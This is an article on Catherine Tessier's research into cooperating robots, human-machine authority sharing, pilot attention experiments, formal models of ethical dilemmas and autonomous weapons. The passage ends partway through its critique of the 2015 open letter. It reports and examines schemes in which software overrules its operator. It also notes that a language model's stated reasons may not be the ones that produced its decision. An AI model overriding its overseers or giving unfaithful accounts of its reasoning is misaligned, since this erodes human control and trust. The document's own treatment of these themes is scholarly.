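# Catherine Tessier on the ethics of autonomous systems and weapons

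## From cooperating drones to control shared by humans and machines, 1990s to 2014

Catherine Tessier is a French researcher in artificial intelligence and robotics. She first studied machines that cooperate with one another, then machines that share control with a person, and from the mid-2010s the ethics of such machines, including weapons. According to the membership list of the French Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), she trained at ENSICA and SUPAERO, two aerospace engineering schools that later merged into ISAE in Toulouse. She received her doctorate in 1988 and her habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, in 1999. She is now a research director at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and its research integrity and ethics officer.

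Tessier has served on ethics committees for both civilian and military research. She belonged to CERNA, the French commission on the ethics of research in digital science and technology, and co-wrote an article on its mission in 2017. According to *Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier* in CNRS News, she led a CERNA working group on research ethics training for doctoral students and sat on a group on autonomous weapons within an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. She has served on the Defence Ethics Committee since 2020. She also sits on France's national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) and on the committee that reviews legal and ethical risks at Inria, the national computer science institute. According to a biography from the CCNE, the national bioethics committee, she was also part of the expert group that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence,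 which member states adopted in 2021.

### What makes a machine autonomous

Tessier's definition of autonomy comes from robotics and is narrower than everyday use. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) take it from the CERNA article, which defines an autonomous machine as one that can operate independently of a human operator or another machine and shows non-trivial behaviour in a complex and changing environment. Their standard example of non-trivial behaviour is working out an action that fits the circumstances. By this definition, a cruise missile is automatic rather than autonomous, because people have made all the choices before launch.

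Such a machine needs two kinds of software. The first, for situation assessment, uses sensor readings and incoming messages to compute a state of the world, such as where the vehicle is, what is moving nearby and how much battery remains. The second computes actions from that state. Because the state is an estimate, an error in it carries over into the action. Situation assessment was Tessier's subject in the 1990s. The bibliography *Catherine Tessier* lists papers on interpreting moving scenes (1996 and 1997), on handling uncertainty in situation assessment (1998) and on where a surveillance system should direct its sensors (1998).

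Lesire and Tessier wrote in *A Hybrid Model for Situation Monitoring and Conflict Prediction* (2006), "Autonomy is not an end in itself in robotic systems." In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), Tessier and Dehais describe autonomy as a relation, in which a machine is autonomous with respect to someone, about some goal. They give three reasons why a person stays involved: algorithms cannot cope with situations nobody designed them for; some decisions, such as military ones, must fall to a human being; and the operator has to be able to take over. Autonomy covers the times when the operator is busy, far away or out of contact.

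### Machines that disagree

When several such machines share a mission, each computes its own state of the world from its own sensors. They may hold different information, pursue different goals or need the same equipment at the same moment. Tessier, Chaudron and Müller (2000) collected ten chapters on this problem in *Conflicting Agents*. An "agent" in this field is anything that acts on its own account, whether a person, a robot or a program. The editors defined conflict through propositional attitudes, which are the stances an agent takes towards a statement, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or intending to bring it about. On this view, a conflict can be a mere difference between two agents, a contradiction or a social dispute. The editors held that agents may avoid, solve, keep or even deliberately create conflicts.

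Several chapters give reasons for the last two options, which look odd in an engineering book. James Marshall, reviewing *Conflicting Agents* in 2003, thought the collection lacked cohesion but found one common thread, a tendency to treat conflict as a source of innovation as well as destruction. One chapter uses conflict to teach, in a tutoring system built on the psychology of cognitive dissonance. Another concludes that conflict helps a group with badly defined problems. A third, by Castelfranchi and Falcone, describes workers who routinely ignore official procedures because the job goes better that way. Marshall inferred that software enforcing the procedures could do damage, and a designer who removes every disagreement may also remove useful information.

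Real vehicles often have trouble coordinating because they are out of contact. If a drone changes its plan while the radio link is down, the rest of the team keeps relying on the old plan. Legras, who wrote a paper with Tessier on forming groups in large teams, proposed one remedy in the thesis *Dynamic organization of teams of autonomous agents through overhearing* (2003). Each vehicle uses every message it receives, including those meant for others, to update its record of which vehicles are working together, and the team forms groups around leaders as communication allows. Bonnet and Tessier, in *Coordination despite constrained communications* (2008), studied satellites that must often decide without consulting one another. These satellites build coalitions step by step and adjust their individual plans accordingly.

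Tessier's colleagues at ONERA worked on mixed teams of vehicles. According to ONERA, the laboratory's Action project has an aerial drone and a ground drone survey an area together. A first layer of software runs each drone individually. It gathers data from sensors, other vehicles and the operator, plans a series of movements and observations, and triggers them as the mission advances. Team planning is built on top of this layer. *Local Plan Execution and Repair in a Hierarchical Structure of Sub-Teams* (Gateau, Barbier and Lesire, 2010) arranges the team's plan as a hierarchy, so that when something goes wrong, the smallest possible sub-team can repair its own part without contacting the whole team over an unreliable link.

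### From levels of autonomy to authority

When Tessier took up the question of how a human operator and a machine should share control, the usual approach was a scale of automation levels. Sheridan and Verplank had published one with ten levels in 1978, and many others followed. Tessier and Dehais object that a scale fixes who does what at each level, has too few levels for the variety of a real mission, and gives no rule for moving between them. Their main objection is that designers tend to treat the operator as an "infallible resort", although operators also misread situations and react late. A theory of the machine's autonomy cannot account for these errors because it describes only the machine.

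So they replaced autonomy with authority, which applies to human and machine alike. The formal version appears in Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*. It starts from a resource, meaning anything a plan depends on: a sensor, the battery, a piece of information, a task, a safety constraint. One agent's authority over a resource, relative to another agent, comes in three grades:

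- *access*: the agent may use the resource, but must wait if the other has it;
- *pre-emption*: the agent may take the resource from the other at any time;
- *control guarantee*: once the agent has the resource, the other cannot take it back.

Whatever one side gains the other loses. Mercier and colleagues draw the possible combinations as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in "places" and move when a "transition" fires; a transition can fire only if every place leading into it holds a token. For a robot and its operator the combinations are these, along with the mirror images of the first two rows:

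| Robot's right | Operator's right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pre-emption | Only the operator can use the resource |
| Access | Pre-emption | The operator can take it at any time; the robot waits |
| Access | Access | Each waits for the other to release it (cooperation) |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Each can take it from the other, endlessly (competition) |

Tessier and Dehais count every combination except the one in which both have access as a potential authority conflict. They also define conflict more practically than the 2000 book does: one agent is in conflict with another if one of the second agent's goals prevents the first from reaching one of its own.

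To detect a conflict, the software needs information about what each party is using and why. Mercier and colleagues turn the robot's plan into a graph in which every arrow means "needs". In their example, a ground robot drives itself to a waypoint. The goal needs the navigation task, and the navigation task needs energy, a known position, a safe distance from obstacles, and the steering.

Now the operator pushes the joystick. The software adds a second navigation task to the graph, with a destination that only the operator knows. This task also needs the steering, which cannot serve two tasks at once, so the Petri net for the steering enters a state that the designers have marked as unwanted. Mercier and colleagues call this a pre-emption conflict. They also define a destruction conflict, in which a task still depends on a resource that no longer exists, such as a failed sensor.

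The conflict is resolved in stages. The robot has only a right of access to the steering, while the operator has the right to pre-empt, so the operator gets it. The robot can then no longer carry out its plan, so the planning software looks for a new one that reaches both destinations without changing anyone's rights. If it finds none, it may change the rights to the steering or another resource. If that also fails, it drops one or more goals.

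If the operator then steers too close to an obstacle, the safe distance is lost while the plan still needs it, which is a destruction conflict. This time the solution lowers the operator's right over the steering and temporarily raises the robot's to pre-emption. An emergency navigation task then takes over the steering and restores the distance.

The contentious part of the scheme is that the machine can overrule its operator. Mercier and colleagues had criticised an earlier model for detecting disagreements between human and machine without settling who should have priority. Under their own procedure, the software always settles this, but they left the criteria that would justify a gain or loss of authority, which they named "meta-authority", to future experiments. Tessier and Dehais later wrote of giving authority to "the most capable agent in the current context". This assumes that something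 in the system can judge capability correctly, but disputes between human and machine are often about which of them is more capable.

### Operators and pilots who persist

The case for treating the operator as fallible came largely from aviation, where Tessier worked with Frédéric Dehais, a human factors researcher at ISAE. In 2003 they and Chaudron presented GHOST, a system for detecting and countering conflicts in pilots' activity, and in 2004 Dehais defended a doctorate at ONERA on the same kind of conflict. The behaviour at issue is perseveration, in which a pilot commits all effort to one objective, such as landing at the planned airfield, and continues after it has become dangerous. It is accompanied by attentional tunnelling, in which the pilot stops taking in anything that would call the plan into question, including alarms. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which the French air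 accident bureau attributes more than 40% of casualties in light aircraft crashes to tunnelling.

This is a problem for cockpit designers, because the pilot may miss an added alarm too. Dehais and Tessier's answer is the cognitive countermeasure. For a few seconds, it removes the display that holds the pilot's attention and shows a short message about the real problem in its place.

They tested the idea at ISAE with the ground robot. A remote operator drove it by hand to identify a target while an eye-tracker recorded the operator's gaze. When the operator was concentrating most, the experimenter faked a battery failure, and the robot began to drive back to base. The screen showed this in three ways: the battery icon turned from green to orange, the control mode blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the text "return to base" appeared. Ten of the 14 participants kept trying to identify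 the target. The other four took between 6 and 35 seconds to understand what was happening.

Tessier and Dehais describe the operators caught in tunnelling as not having seen the relevant information. But in Mercier and colleagues' results, only three of the ten participants who did not work out what was happening had looked at none of the three signs. The other seven had looked at one or two. All four who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. At least part of the failure seems to lie in making sense of the signs, which a brighter or louder signal would not obviously fix.

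In a second experiment, with 12 people, the software removed the camera view for four seconds and displayed "Battery failure, robot returning to base". All 12 then looked at all three signs, and 10 handed back control at once. The other two said they had fully understood but thought there was time to finish before the battery ran out. The countermeasure had corrected their understanding of the situation, but they still disagreed about what to do, and the rules of authority have to settle that kind of disagreement.

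The effect is large for such small groups, but the comparison is between two separate experiments, and people were not randomly assigned to them. The counts also differ between publications. Tessier and Dehais report 9 of 13 operators in tunnelling and 9 of 11 giving back control. That is one participant fewer in each experiment, which they do not explain, though it barely changes the proportions.

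A countermeasure is useful only if the software can detect when it is needed. Tessier and Dehais combined five measurements: the share of time spent looking at the video, the number of screen areas visited, switches between areas, heart rate, and variation in heart rate. Expert rules turned these into scores for focus and cardiac stress, and then into one alert level for tunnelling. They show results for two people, one who missed the conflict and one who understood it. The alert reached its highest level in both during manual driving, before the conflict began, and fell only in the second person, within about ten seconds of the conflict's end. In these two cases, the alert level followed concentration, which the task required anyway, and would not have shown in time which operator needed help.

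Dehais continued this research. ISAE-SUPAERO lists a project on cognitive countermeasures for pilots that he led from 2018 to 2020, funded by the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, the electronics company Thales and the French defence innovation agency. Industry evidently took the idea seriously, but its support is weaker evidence that the countermeasures work than a trial with airline crews in service would be.

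### When the autopilot changes mode

The robot operators missed a change that was displayed on their screen. In a modern cockpit, the autopilot can also change mode with little or no notice, and the crew keeps flying as if it had not. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) looked for a way to identify such conflicts at the design stage.

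Their Petri net has one token for the autopilot's actual state and another for the state the pilot has reason to believe it is in. When the pilot presses a button, both tokens move together. When the autopilot changes mode by itself and the pilot gets no notice, or misses it, only the first token moves. A later transition that needs both tokens in the same state can then never fire. A computer can search the net for these dead transitions, which avoids the hopeless task of listing everything a pilot might wrongly believe.

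Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot modelled on real ones, analysed it in this way and found three dead transitions. They then built all three into a 15-minute flight in a moving simulator, flown by ten general aviation pilots with 55 to 12,000 hours of experience. In the first situation, air traffic control orders the pilot to level off below an oncoming aircraft, but the plane is close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot starts to climb to slow it down. In the second, a jet stream causes a brief overspeed and the autopilot disconnects, but the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm. In the third, the pilot has ordered a descent, but two protective rules combine to make the aircraft fly level.

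| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed it | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed when told to level off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after overspeed | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when told to descend | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The paper's summary differs slightly from these individual results, with eight pilots missing the first conflict and everyone noticing the third. Either way, the results are striking because the experimenters had told the pilots the purpose of the study, made them recite the autopilot's logic, and taken them through all three situations in an hour of training just before the flight. In the third situation, only one pilot claimed to have understood what the autopilot was doing, while the others thought it had broken down.

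The formal analysis had treated the three traps as equal, but the pilots plainly did not find them so. In the second situation they were already watching the altimeter because the aircraft was close to its assigned height, whereas in the first they were busy entering instructions during the climb. The Petri net can locate traps but not rank them, and Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find them all. The flight also included only situations that the model had flagged. Without some that it had classed as safe, the results cannot show how well it separates dangerous designs from harmless ones.

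Simulators let researchers safely stage a rare emergency ten times and record what each pilot did and when. They are much less useful for estimating how often the same thing would happen in service. Aviation rules require a catastrophic event to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and a test with ten volunteers cannot establish a probability that low. The volunteers were also light aircraft pilots, who are less used to automation than airline crews. All of them met the three conflicts in the same order, so the effect of each conflict is hard to separate from the effects of workload and practice.

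Pizziol and colleagues propose three remedies for a trap that an experiment has confirmed. Designers can change the autopilot's logic, which is the most effective remedy but not always possible, because an autopilot cannot keep flying an aircraft beyond its limits and has to disconnect. They can also add a message to the display that explains the autopilot's change of behaviour, such as "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". Or airlines can train crews on the situation repeatedly, although eight of nine pilots climbed towards the other aircraft after an hour's practice on the same day.

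## Putting ethical reasoning into a machine, 2014 to 2019

Tessier and Dehais's rules of authority determine whether the human or the machine acts, but they do not help when every available action harms someone. Tessier worked on that problem in ETHICAA, a project on ethics and autonomous agents that the French National Research Agency funded for 55 months from January 2014. Grégory Bonnet, a computer scientist in Caen, coordinated the project, and ONERA was one of the partners. ETHICAA's two guiding questions were what someone needs to know to judge such a situation, and which formal tools would let a machine reason with ethical principles.

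Researchers call this field machine ethics. It was small. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 48 systems described in enough detail to build. In ETHICAA's white paper *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), Tessier and twelve others describe a "value" inside a machine as a piece of knowledge in computable form, which is far narrower than what philosophers mean by the word. They insist that the machine itself will never be ethical and that, at most, people may regard its behaviour as ethical.

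Tessier's own part of the work, with Claire Saurel and the doctoral student Vincent Bonnemains, led to *Embedded ethics*. Bonnemains and colleagues argue that some machines will have to make choices that a person would make on ethical grounds. A rescue robot has to pick which earthquake victim to help first, and a home-care robot has to weigh its user's privacy against nursing needs. They also envisaged a use that follows from authority sharing, in which a machine shows its operator the arguments for and against each option, including some from ethical traditions the operator would not have considered.

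The ONERA team wrote explicit models of three ethical frameworks and compared their answers, because the alternatives had drawbacks. A list of rules would be simpler, but rules can conflict. For example, a motorway may have a minimum speed of 80 km/h, while black ice calls for 30 at most. Ranking the rules solves that case, but not a true dilemma, in which every option overrides some moral principle. A machine that learns from human examples could also learn people's misconduct, and could generalise where it should judge by context.

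### The fat man on the bridge

Their test case is a well-known variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and you are on a bridge with a fat man. Pushing him off would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley and save the five.

The model describes the world as a list of facts, each of which has two opposed values, such as alive and dead. A *decision* is a choice to act or to do nothing. It leads to an *event*, and the event changes some of the facts:

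- push → the trolley hits the fat man → [fat man dead, five alive]
- do nothing → the trolley hits the five → [fat man alive, five dead]

Bonnemains and colleagues separate decisions from events because the world also changes when the machine does nothing. A model that includes only actions has trouble representing a choice to let something happen.

Each framework then returns one of three judgements on a decision: acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

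- *Utilitarian ethics* looks only at the resulting facts, sorted into positive and negative. One decision beats another if its positive facts are preferable to the other's positive facts and its negative facts are preferable to the other's negative facts. If either comparison fails, the judgement is undetermined.
- *Deontological ethics* looks only at the nature of the decision, which the designer has labelled good, neutral or bad. Good and neutral decisions are acceptable, whatever follows from them.
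- *The Doctrine of Double Effect* sets three conditions. The decision must be good or neutral in itself, no negative fact may be the means to a positive one, and the negative facts must be proportionate to the positive ones.

The doctrine also requires that the harm not be the aim. The model leaves this condition out by assuming that the machine never aims at anything negative. That is a safe assumption for a care robot but a large one for a weapon, whose designer may have listed an enemy's death as a positive fact.

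For the fat man dilemma, the team entered the preferences most people would expect, ranking five lives above one and one death above five. They labelled pushing the man as bad and doing nothing as neutral.

| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the fat man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

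Under Double Effect, pushing passes the test of proportion but fails the other two, since it is bad in itself and uses a death as a means. Doing nothing passes those two but fails on proportion, because saving one life does not justify five deaths. A philosopher can accept that both options are wrong, but that answer is little use to a machine. If it picks neither, time will run out and it will have done nothing, which is one of the two options the framework rules out.

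### The drone dilemma

The team then designed a military case of their own. Intelligence reports that an automated missile launcher is set to target an allied ammunition factory of high strategic value. An allied drone is on its way to destroy the launcher when a missile takes off towards a supply shed with civilians nearby. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but leaves the missile to harm the civilians.

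Four facts describe the situation: whether the civilians are safe, whether the drone is intact, whether it has reached its goal, and whether the factory is out of danger. Shielding the civilians makes the first fact positive and the other three negative. Destroying the launcher reverses all four.

Utilitarian ethics at first gives no verdict, because the model has no way to compare people with equipment. The team therefore sorted the facts into two "fields", human lives and goods, and ranked lives above goods. This makes shielding acceptable and destroying the launcher unacceptable. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that under this ranking any fact about lives, however small, outweighs any fact about goods, however large. The verdict also depends on which facts go into which field. The factory counts as goods, and the model omits the people who work there or who depend on its ammunition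 at the front.

Deontological ethics accepts both decisions, because the team labelled both as good.

Double Effect rejects shielding because the drone's destruction is a negative fact and, in the team's reading, the means by which the civilians survive. The team found this result uncomfortable and asked whether people should not expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake. It is debatable whether the destruction is the means. The civilians are safe because the missile hits something before it reaches the shed, and they would be just as safe if the drone survived the impact. The rule also applies however minor the harm is. If a designer lists a broken window as a negative fact, a rescue robot may not break one to reach someone in a fire.

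Destroying the launcher fares better, since harm to the civilians is not a means to anything. That leaves proportion, and here the team had to compare one harm with three benefits: an intact drone, a goal reached and a safe factory. They had entered single comparisons by hand, among them that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. To get from single facts to whole sets, they tried two rules:

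- *EachForOne*: every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit.
- *OneForEach*: every benefit must have at least one harm that is proportionate to it.

Destroying the launcher passes under EachForOne because saving the factory offsets the harm. It fails under OneForEach because the harm is out of proportion to saving the drone.

| Framework | Shield the civilians | Destroy the launcher | Designer's input that settles it |
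|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, no ranking | Undetermined | Undetermined | Lives and goods left incomparable |
| Utilitarian, with ranking | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Lives placed above goods |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable | Both decisions labelled good |
| Double Effect, EachForOne | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Harm to civilians proportionate to saving the factory |
| Double Effect, OneForEach | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | The same harm not proportionate to saving the drone |

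The choice between the two rules matters because OneForEach behaves strangely as a test of proportion. A decision can fail it because of an extra benefit but never because of an extra harm. For example, destroying the launcher would pass if it saved only the factory, even with the same harm to the same civilians.

The team's own examples show that the verdict can depend on which proportionality rule is used. An earlier workshop paper by Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, describes a boy called Sam who wants a sweet. Stealing it will bring guilt, which he considers proportionate to getting the sweet, and punishment, which he does not. EachForOne rejects the theft because of the punishment. OneForEach allows it because the guilt alone satisfies the rule. *Embedded ethics* adds "becoming a murderer" to the harms from pushing the fat man, which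 makes the harms disproportionate under EachForOne but changes nothing under OneForEach.

EachForOne is the more sensible of the two, but it weighs each harm separately and never adds anything up, so the same benefit can justify any number of harms.

### What the designer supplies

The verdicts on the drone depended on the designer's choices as well as on the frameworks. The designer chose which facts to include and whether each was positive or negative, labelled the decisions, ranked lives above goods, entered the proportionality comparisons, marked what was a means to what, and picked the rule for combining. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a merit of the method. Writing a moral judgement in formal terms shows where the subjective choices are, though it does not make the judgement objective. Someone who disagrees with the verdict on the drone can therefore find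 the exact line to object to.

They admit other limits. The team assumes that the machine has complete and certain information about every possible decision and its effects, which no real drone has. The utilitarian model covers only the immediate result of a decision. The models are the team's own interpretations of ethical frameworks that philosophers disagree about, and they leave out virtue ethics, which judges character over time.

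They also assume that something has already recognised the situation as a dilemma. The ETHICAA white paper gives a test for this, which counts a situation as a dilemma if every possible decision either has at least one negative consequence or is bad in itself. The test is precise, but almost every decision has some negative consequence, if only the use of fuel, so it will flag either far too many situations or only those with consequences the designer chose to list. It can also miss a real dilemma if a harmful consequence goes undetected.

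*Embedded ethics* concludes that no single framework is enough, since each has cases that it cannot decide or decides badly. The team wanted to use several together, and suggested comparing their judgements through game theory, voting or multi-criteria methods. Merging the verdicts is hard because the obvious method is to weight them, which the white paper that Bonnemains and Tessier helped to write calls a danger. If one framework has a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, the only defence of the resulting decision is that it got the highest number. The same objection applies to a military drone that may fire if civilian deaths stay below a set number. ETHICAA does accept numbers for things that can be counted, such as victims or money, but even then it warns against comparing things that have nothing in common except that someone has turned them into figures.

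### Trolleys and self-driving cars

By 2018 the best-known use of trolley problems was the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Bonnemains and colleagues object that the site describes the possible victims by category, such as young or old, athletic or obese, law-abiding or not, so visitors can hardly choose on any other basis. In their own model, they instead assume that one human life is exactly equal to another. They call this a strong assumption, made to avoid ranking lives.

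The white paper goes further and calls the car version of the trolley dilemma "largely imaginary". It presents the Uber crash of 18 March 2018, in which a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, as raising a more realistic question. According to the paper, which was written before the official investigation ended, the sensors detected her, but the company had set the software to ignore obstacles it classified as harmless, such as plastic bags, because braking for them made the ride uncomfortable. If that is right, engineers made the ethical choice between a smooth ride and stopping for everything months earlier, when they set a threshold, and a module for resolving dilemmas would not have detected that choice.

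This is slightly at odds with the rest of the project. The same white paper uses a car that must choose between its passenger and five careless youngsters to explain why ethical dilemmas are difficult, and *Embedded ethics* lists unavoidable crashes among its reasons for building ethical machines. Trolley cases are a poor guide to the decisions a car will actually face, but the two positions are compatible if such cases are used only to test whether a formal model gives sensible answers.

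### Arkin's governor

The most ambitious proposal in machine ethics was a robot soldier designed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Its "ethical governor" checks each lethal action before it happens and blocks any that would break the rules. In Bonnemains and colleagues' summary, the design treats the laws of war as constraints, and a separate "ethical adaptor" can respond to results only by making those constraints stricter. Arkin argued that such robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers because they would stay calm in any circumstances and follow the laws of war.

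Tessier and her co-authors gave two replies. One is in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018), an article mainly about an open letter against autonomous weapons. They point out that the laws Arkin wanted to program include discrimination, which requires soldiers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and proportionality. Neither is easy to formalise, because there is no obvious way to derive concrete criteria from such abstract principles. Recognition software of the time matched sensor signals against a database of large objects, such as tanks and radars, and could not tell whether civilians were standing next to them. In many wars, fighters wear no uniform. If people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, a machine will not learn to do so from the same photographs.

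The argument about proportionality is the stronger half. The legal rule forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Ganascia and colleagues describe it in two other ways, as a match between means and intended effect and as a response in proportion to the attack. The drone dilemma illustrates the difficulty better than their article does. It contains a formal relation of proportionality with well-defined mathematical properties, but the relation could not determine whether the factory was worth the harm until someone typed in the answer, without knowing how many civilians there were.

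The other reply comes from *Embedded ethics*. Bonnemains and colleagues argue that calling a machine "more ethical" than a person assumes that ethical considerations "could be ordered on a single scale", which is hardly ever possible in real situations.

That is a fair objection to a sweeping claim, but Arkin needs only a narrower one. If robots committed fewer unlawful killings than soldiers and did no worse in other respects, we could call them better without measuring everything on a single scale. The utilitarian rule in *Embedded ethics* works the same way. It ranks one decision above another only if it is better on both the good and the bad, and otherwise leaves the two unranked.

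Arkin's case has other strengths that go unanswered. Soldiers have no formal definition of proportionality either, and some, out of fear or anger, kill people they know to be civilians. The example of the child soldiers concerns perception, whereas Arkin's claim was largely about restraint. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear. Tolmeijer and colleagues also report a more general argument from the field, that preventing a machine from acting is itself a moral choice and gives up any good the machine would have done.

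A governor that withholds fire in doubtful cases would not need to solve the hard ones, but it would still need to recognise a dilemma in order to identify which cases are doubtful. The governor seems most plausible where targets are unmistakable and civilians are absent, and least plausible in towns, where soldiers' misconduct does the most harm. Neither reply includes data on how soldiers or machines perform, so the dispute over which would do better remains open.

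Engineers still build ethical governors. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes one for robot arms that learned its judgements from a collection of everyday moral examples. A small language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score by adding 0.6 times that probability to 0.2 times each of two measures of how the probabilities are spread. If the score reaches a threshold, the governor moves the arm to a safe position. The ETHICAA white paper warned about this kind of weighting, and one of the two spread measures rises when the model is confident that a task is safe. In the test, the model was right about 73% of the time and missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe cases, nearly a third. Because its only input is the task description,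 it also cannot detect a person in front of the arm who is missing from that description.

### Justifying a judgement to the operator

If several frameworks disagree and no formula should merge them, somebody has to choose, and the ONERA team next set out to help that person. Bonnemains's thesis had produced a way to identify dilemmas and compute judgements on them. ONERA's *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome*, a proposal for a follow-up doctorate under Tessier and Saurel with a 2019 reference number, observes that judgements alone are of little use to an operator. They are least useful when the frameworks contradict one another about one decision or when one framework gives the same answer for every decision, and both happen in the drone dilemma.

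Under the proposal, the designer of the algorithm is responsible for the choice if the robot is fully autonomous, and the operator is responsible if authority is shared. Either would need reasons they can understand. The plan was to add further ethical frameworks, generate justifications for each judgement, and test them on volunteers acting as robot operators.

The white paper distinguishes an explanation, which describes how the machine computed a decision, from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is a good one. For the drone, "lives rank above goods, so shielding is acceptable" is an explanation. A justification would have to give reasons for the ranking, and the model contains none, because the ranking was an input.

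Time is the other constraint. In the ISAE experiments, a single short on-screen message got most operators to hand back control, but it reported a flat battery. An argument about civilians and factories takes longer to read, and the operator would have to read it while the missile is already in the air. The white paper describes a similar problem inside the machine, which may take so long to compute an ethical decision that no time is left to act on it. The paper suggests, among other things, working out the answers in advance, at the risk of meeting a situation that nobody foresaw.

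Systems built on large language models, which in 2026 get their values from training and from written principles, avoid some of these difficulties. Nobody has to list the facts for them or enter each comparison by hand, and they can often recognise a dilemma from a description. But whoever writes the principles and picks the training examples still decides what takes priority, and principles in plain language conflict just as rules do. These choices are also harder to find in a trained network, which has no line a critic can point to like the one in *Embedded ethics* that puts lives above goods. A language model will give reasons for a decision when asked, but they may not be the ones that produced it.

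## The word "autonomous" and the call to ban weapons, 2014 to 2018

While the ETHICAA team was writing formal models of ethical judgement, Tessier was also helping to advise robot designers. She sat on CERNA, the commission that collectively wrote the report *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014). She and five co-authors summarised it in English in *CERNA Mission and Context* (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017).

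CERNA declined to write new ethical rules, because the technology would soon overtake them. It gave researchers questions to work through at the design stage instead. Seven of its recommendations concern autonomy:

- *Taking over*: establish when the operator may take control from the machine, when the machine may take it from the operator, and whether a person can switch off the autonomous functions.
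- *Hidden decisions*: make sure the robot takes no decision without the operator's knowledge.
- *Effects on the operator*: watch for trust bias, the tendency to rely too much on the robot's decisions, and for the "moral buffer", the tendency to feel detached from what the robot does.
- *Limits of the software*: state what the programs for perception and decision cannot do, including any that are meant to give the robot moral conduct.
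- *Similar situations*: test how well the software tells them apart, especially if the decision rests on nothing else.
- *Predictability*: analyse every state that the human and the robot can reach together, including failures by either.
- *Tracing*: build in recording tools from the start, so that experts, operators and users can each get an explanation.

Investigators also need tracing to work out who is liable for harm, because it records what the robot did. The first two items are the closest to Tessier's own research. The second addresses the kind of mismatch between pilot and autopilot that she studied with Pizziol and Dehais.

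The recommendations are mostly for researchers to investigate something or to be aware of it. A designer could follow all seven and still build a weapon that chooses its own targets, as long as it kept the operator informed. CERNA noted in 2014 that the chain of command still decided when armed robots fired. It thought it "not impossible" that on-board software would one day decide alone, and asked on what basis the software would do so. Three years later, Grinbaum and colleagues thought it "very likely" that people would share decisions with drones and military robots, and possible that people would hand those decisions over entirely.

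CERNA also recommended that researchers who speak in public about a social question related to their work keep their expert knowledge separate from their personal opinions. Tessier and two colleagues later judged a famous open letter by much the same standard.

### Which functions the machine performs

Tessier objects to the phrase "autonomous weapon" because it covers very different devices. Ganascia and colleagues mention a machine that reacts to a predefined signal, one that recognises a target's signature and adjusts its path to hit it, and one that searches an area for a target of a given type. Chatila and Tessier, in *A Guide to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, make the same point in nearly the same words. Both texts propose asking instead which functions people have handed to software, within what limits, and how the machine shares authority with an operator during the mission.

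In an armed drone, for example, the autopilot handles navigation, as autopilots have done for decades, and hardly anyone objects. Recognising a target by its stored signature is more sensitive, because the software takes no account of who is standing nearby. The decision to fire is the most sensitive, and in 2018 a person supervised it "before and/or during" the mission.

That "before" covers very different cases. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, flies to an area, searches for radar emissions and dives onto the source. A person approves the launch but may not know which radar it will hit. Whether that counts as human supervision depends on how much can change between the approval and the strike, so a list of functions also needs to include times.

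The functional approach lets people disagree about something specific, but functions that each look acceptable can combine into a weapon that finds and kills someone with no human involved. A treaty has to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and the French Defence Ethics Committee later drew one using its own definitions.

### The case against the open letter

Researchers released the letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. By 2018, more than 3,700 researchers and 20,000 other people had signed it, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It defined autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They feared a global arms race that would make these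 weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers said they shared the signatories' unease but found the arguments poorly grounded in science. They also disliked the phrase "killer robot", because "killer" suggests that the machine intends to kill and is not a word people use for missiles.

Ganascia and colleagues first object that the concept of autonomous weapons is obscure. The letter does use "autonomous weapon", "AI weapon" and "AI arms" interchangeably, although a missile with an AI route planner need not be autonomous and an autopilot can work without any AI. But they also count a laser-guided missile as autonomous, even though a person usually marks its target with a laser. The letter expressly excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones whose targets people choose,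 so it is less vague than they suggest.

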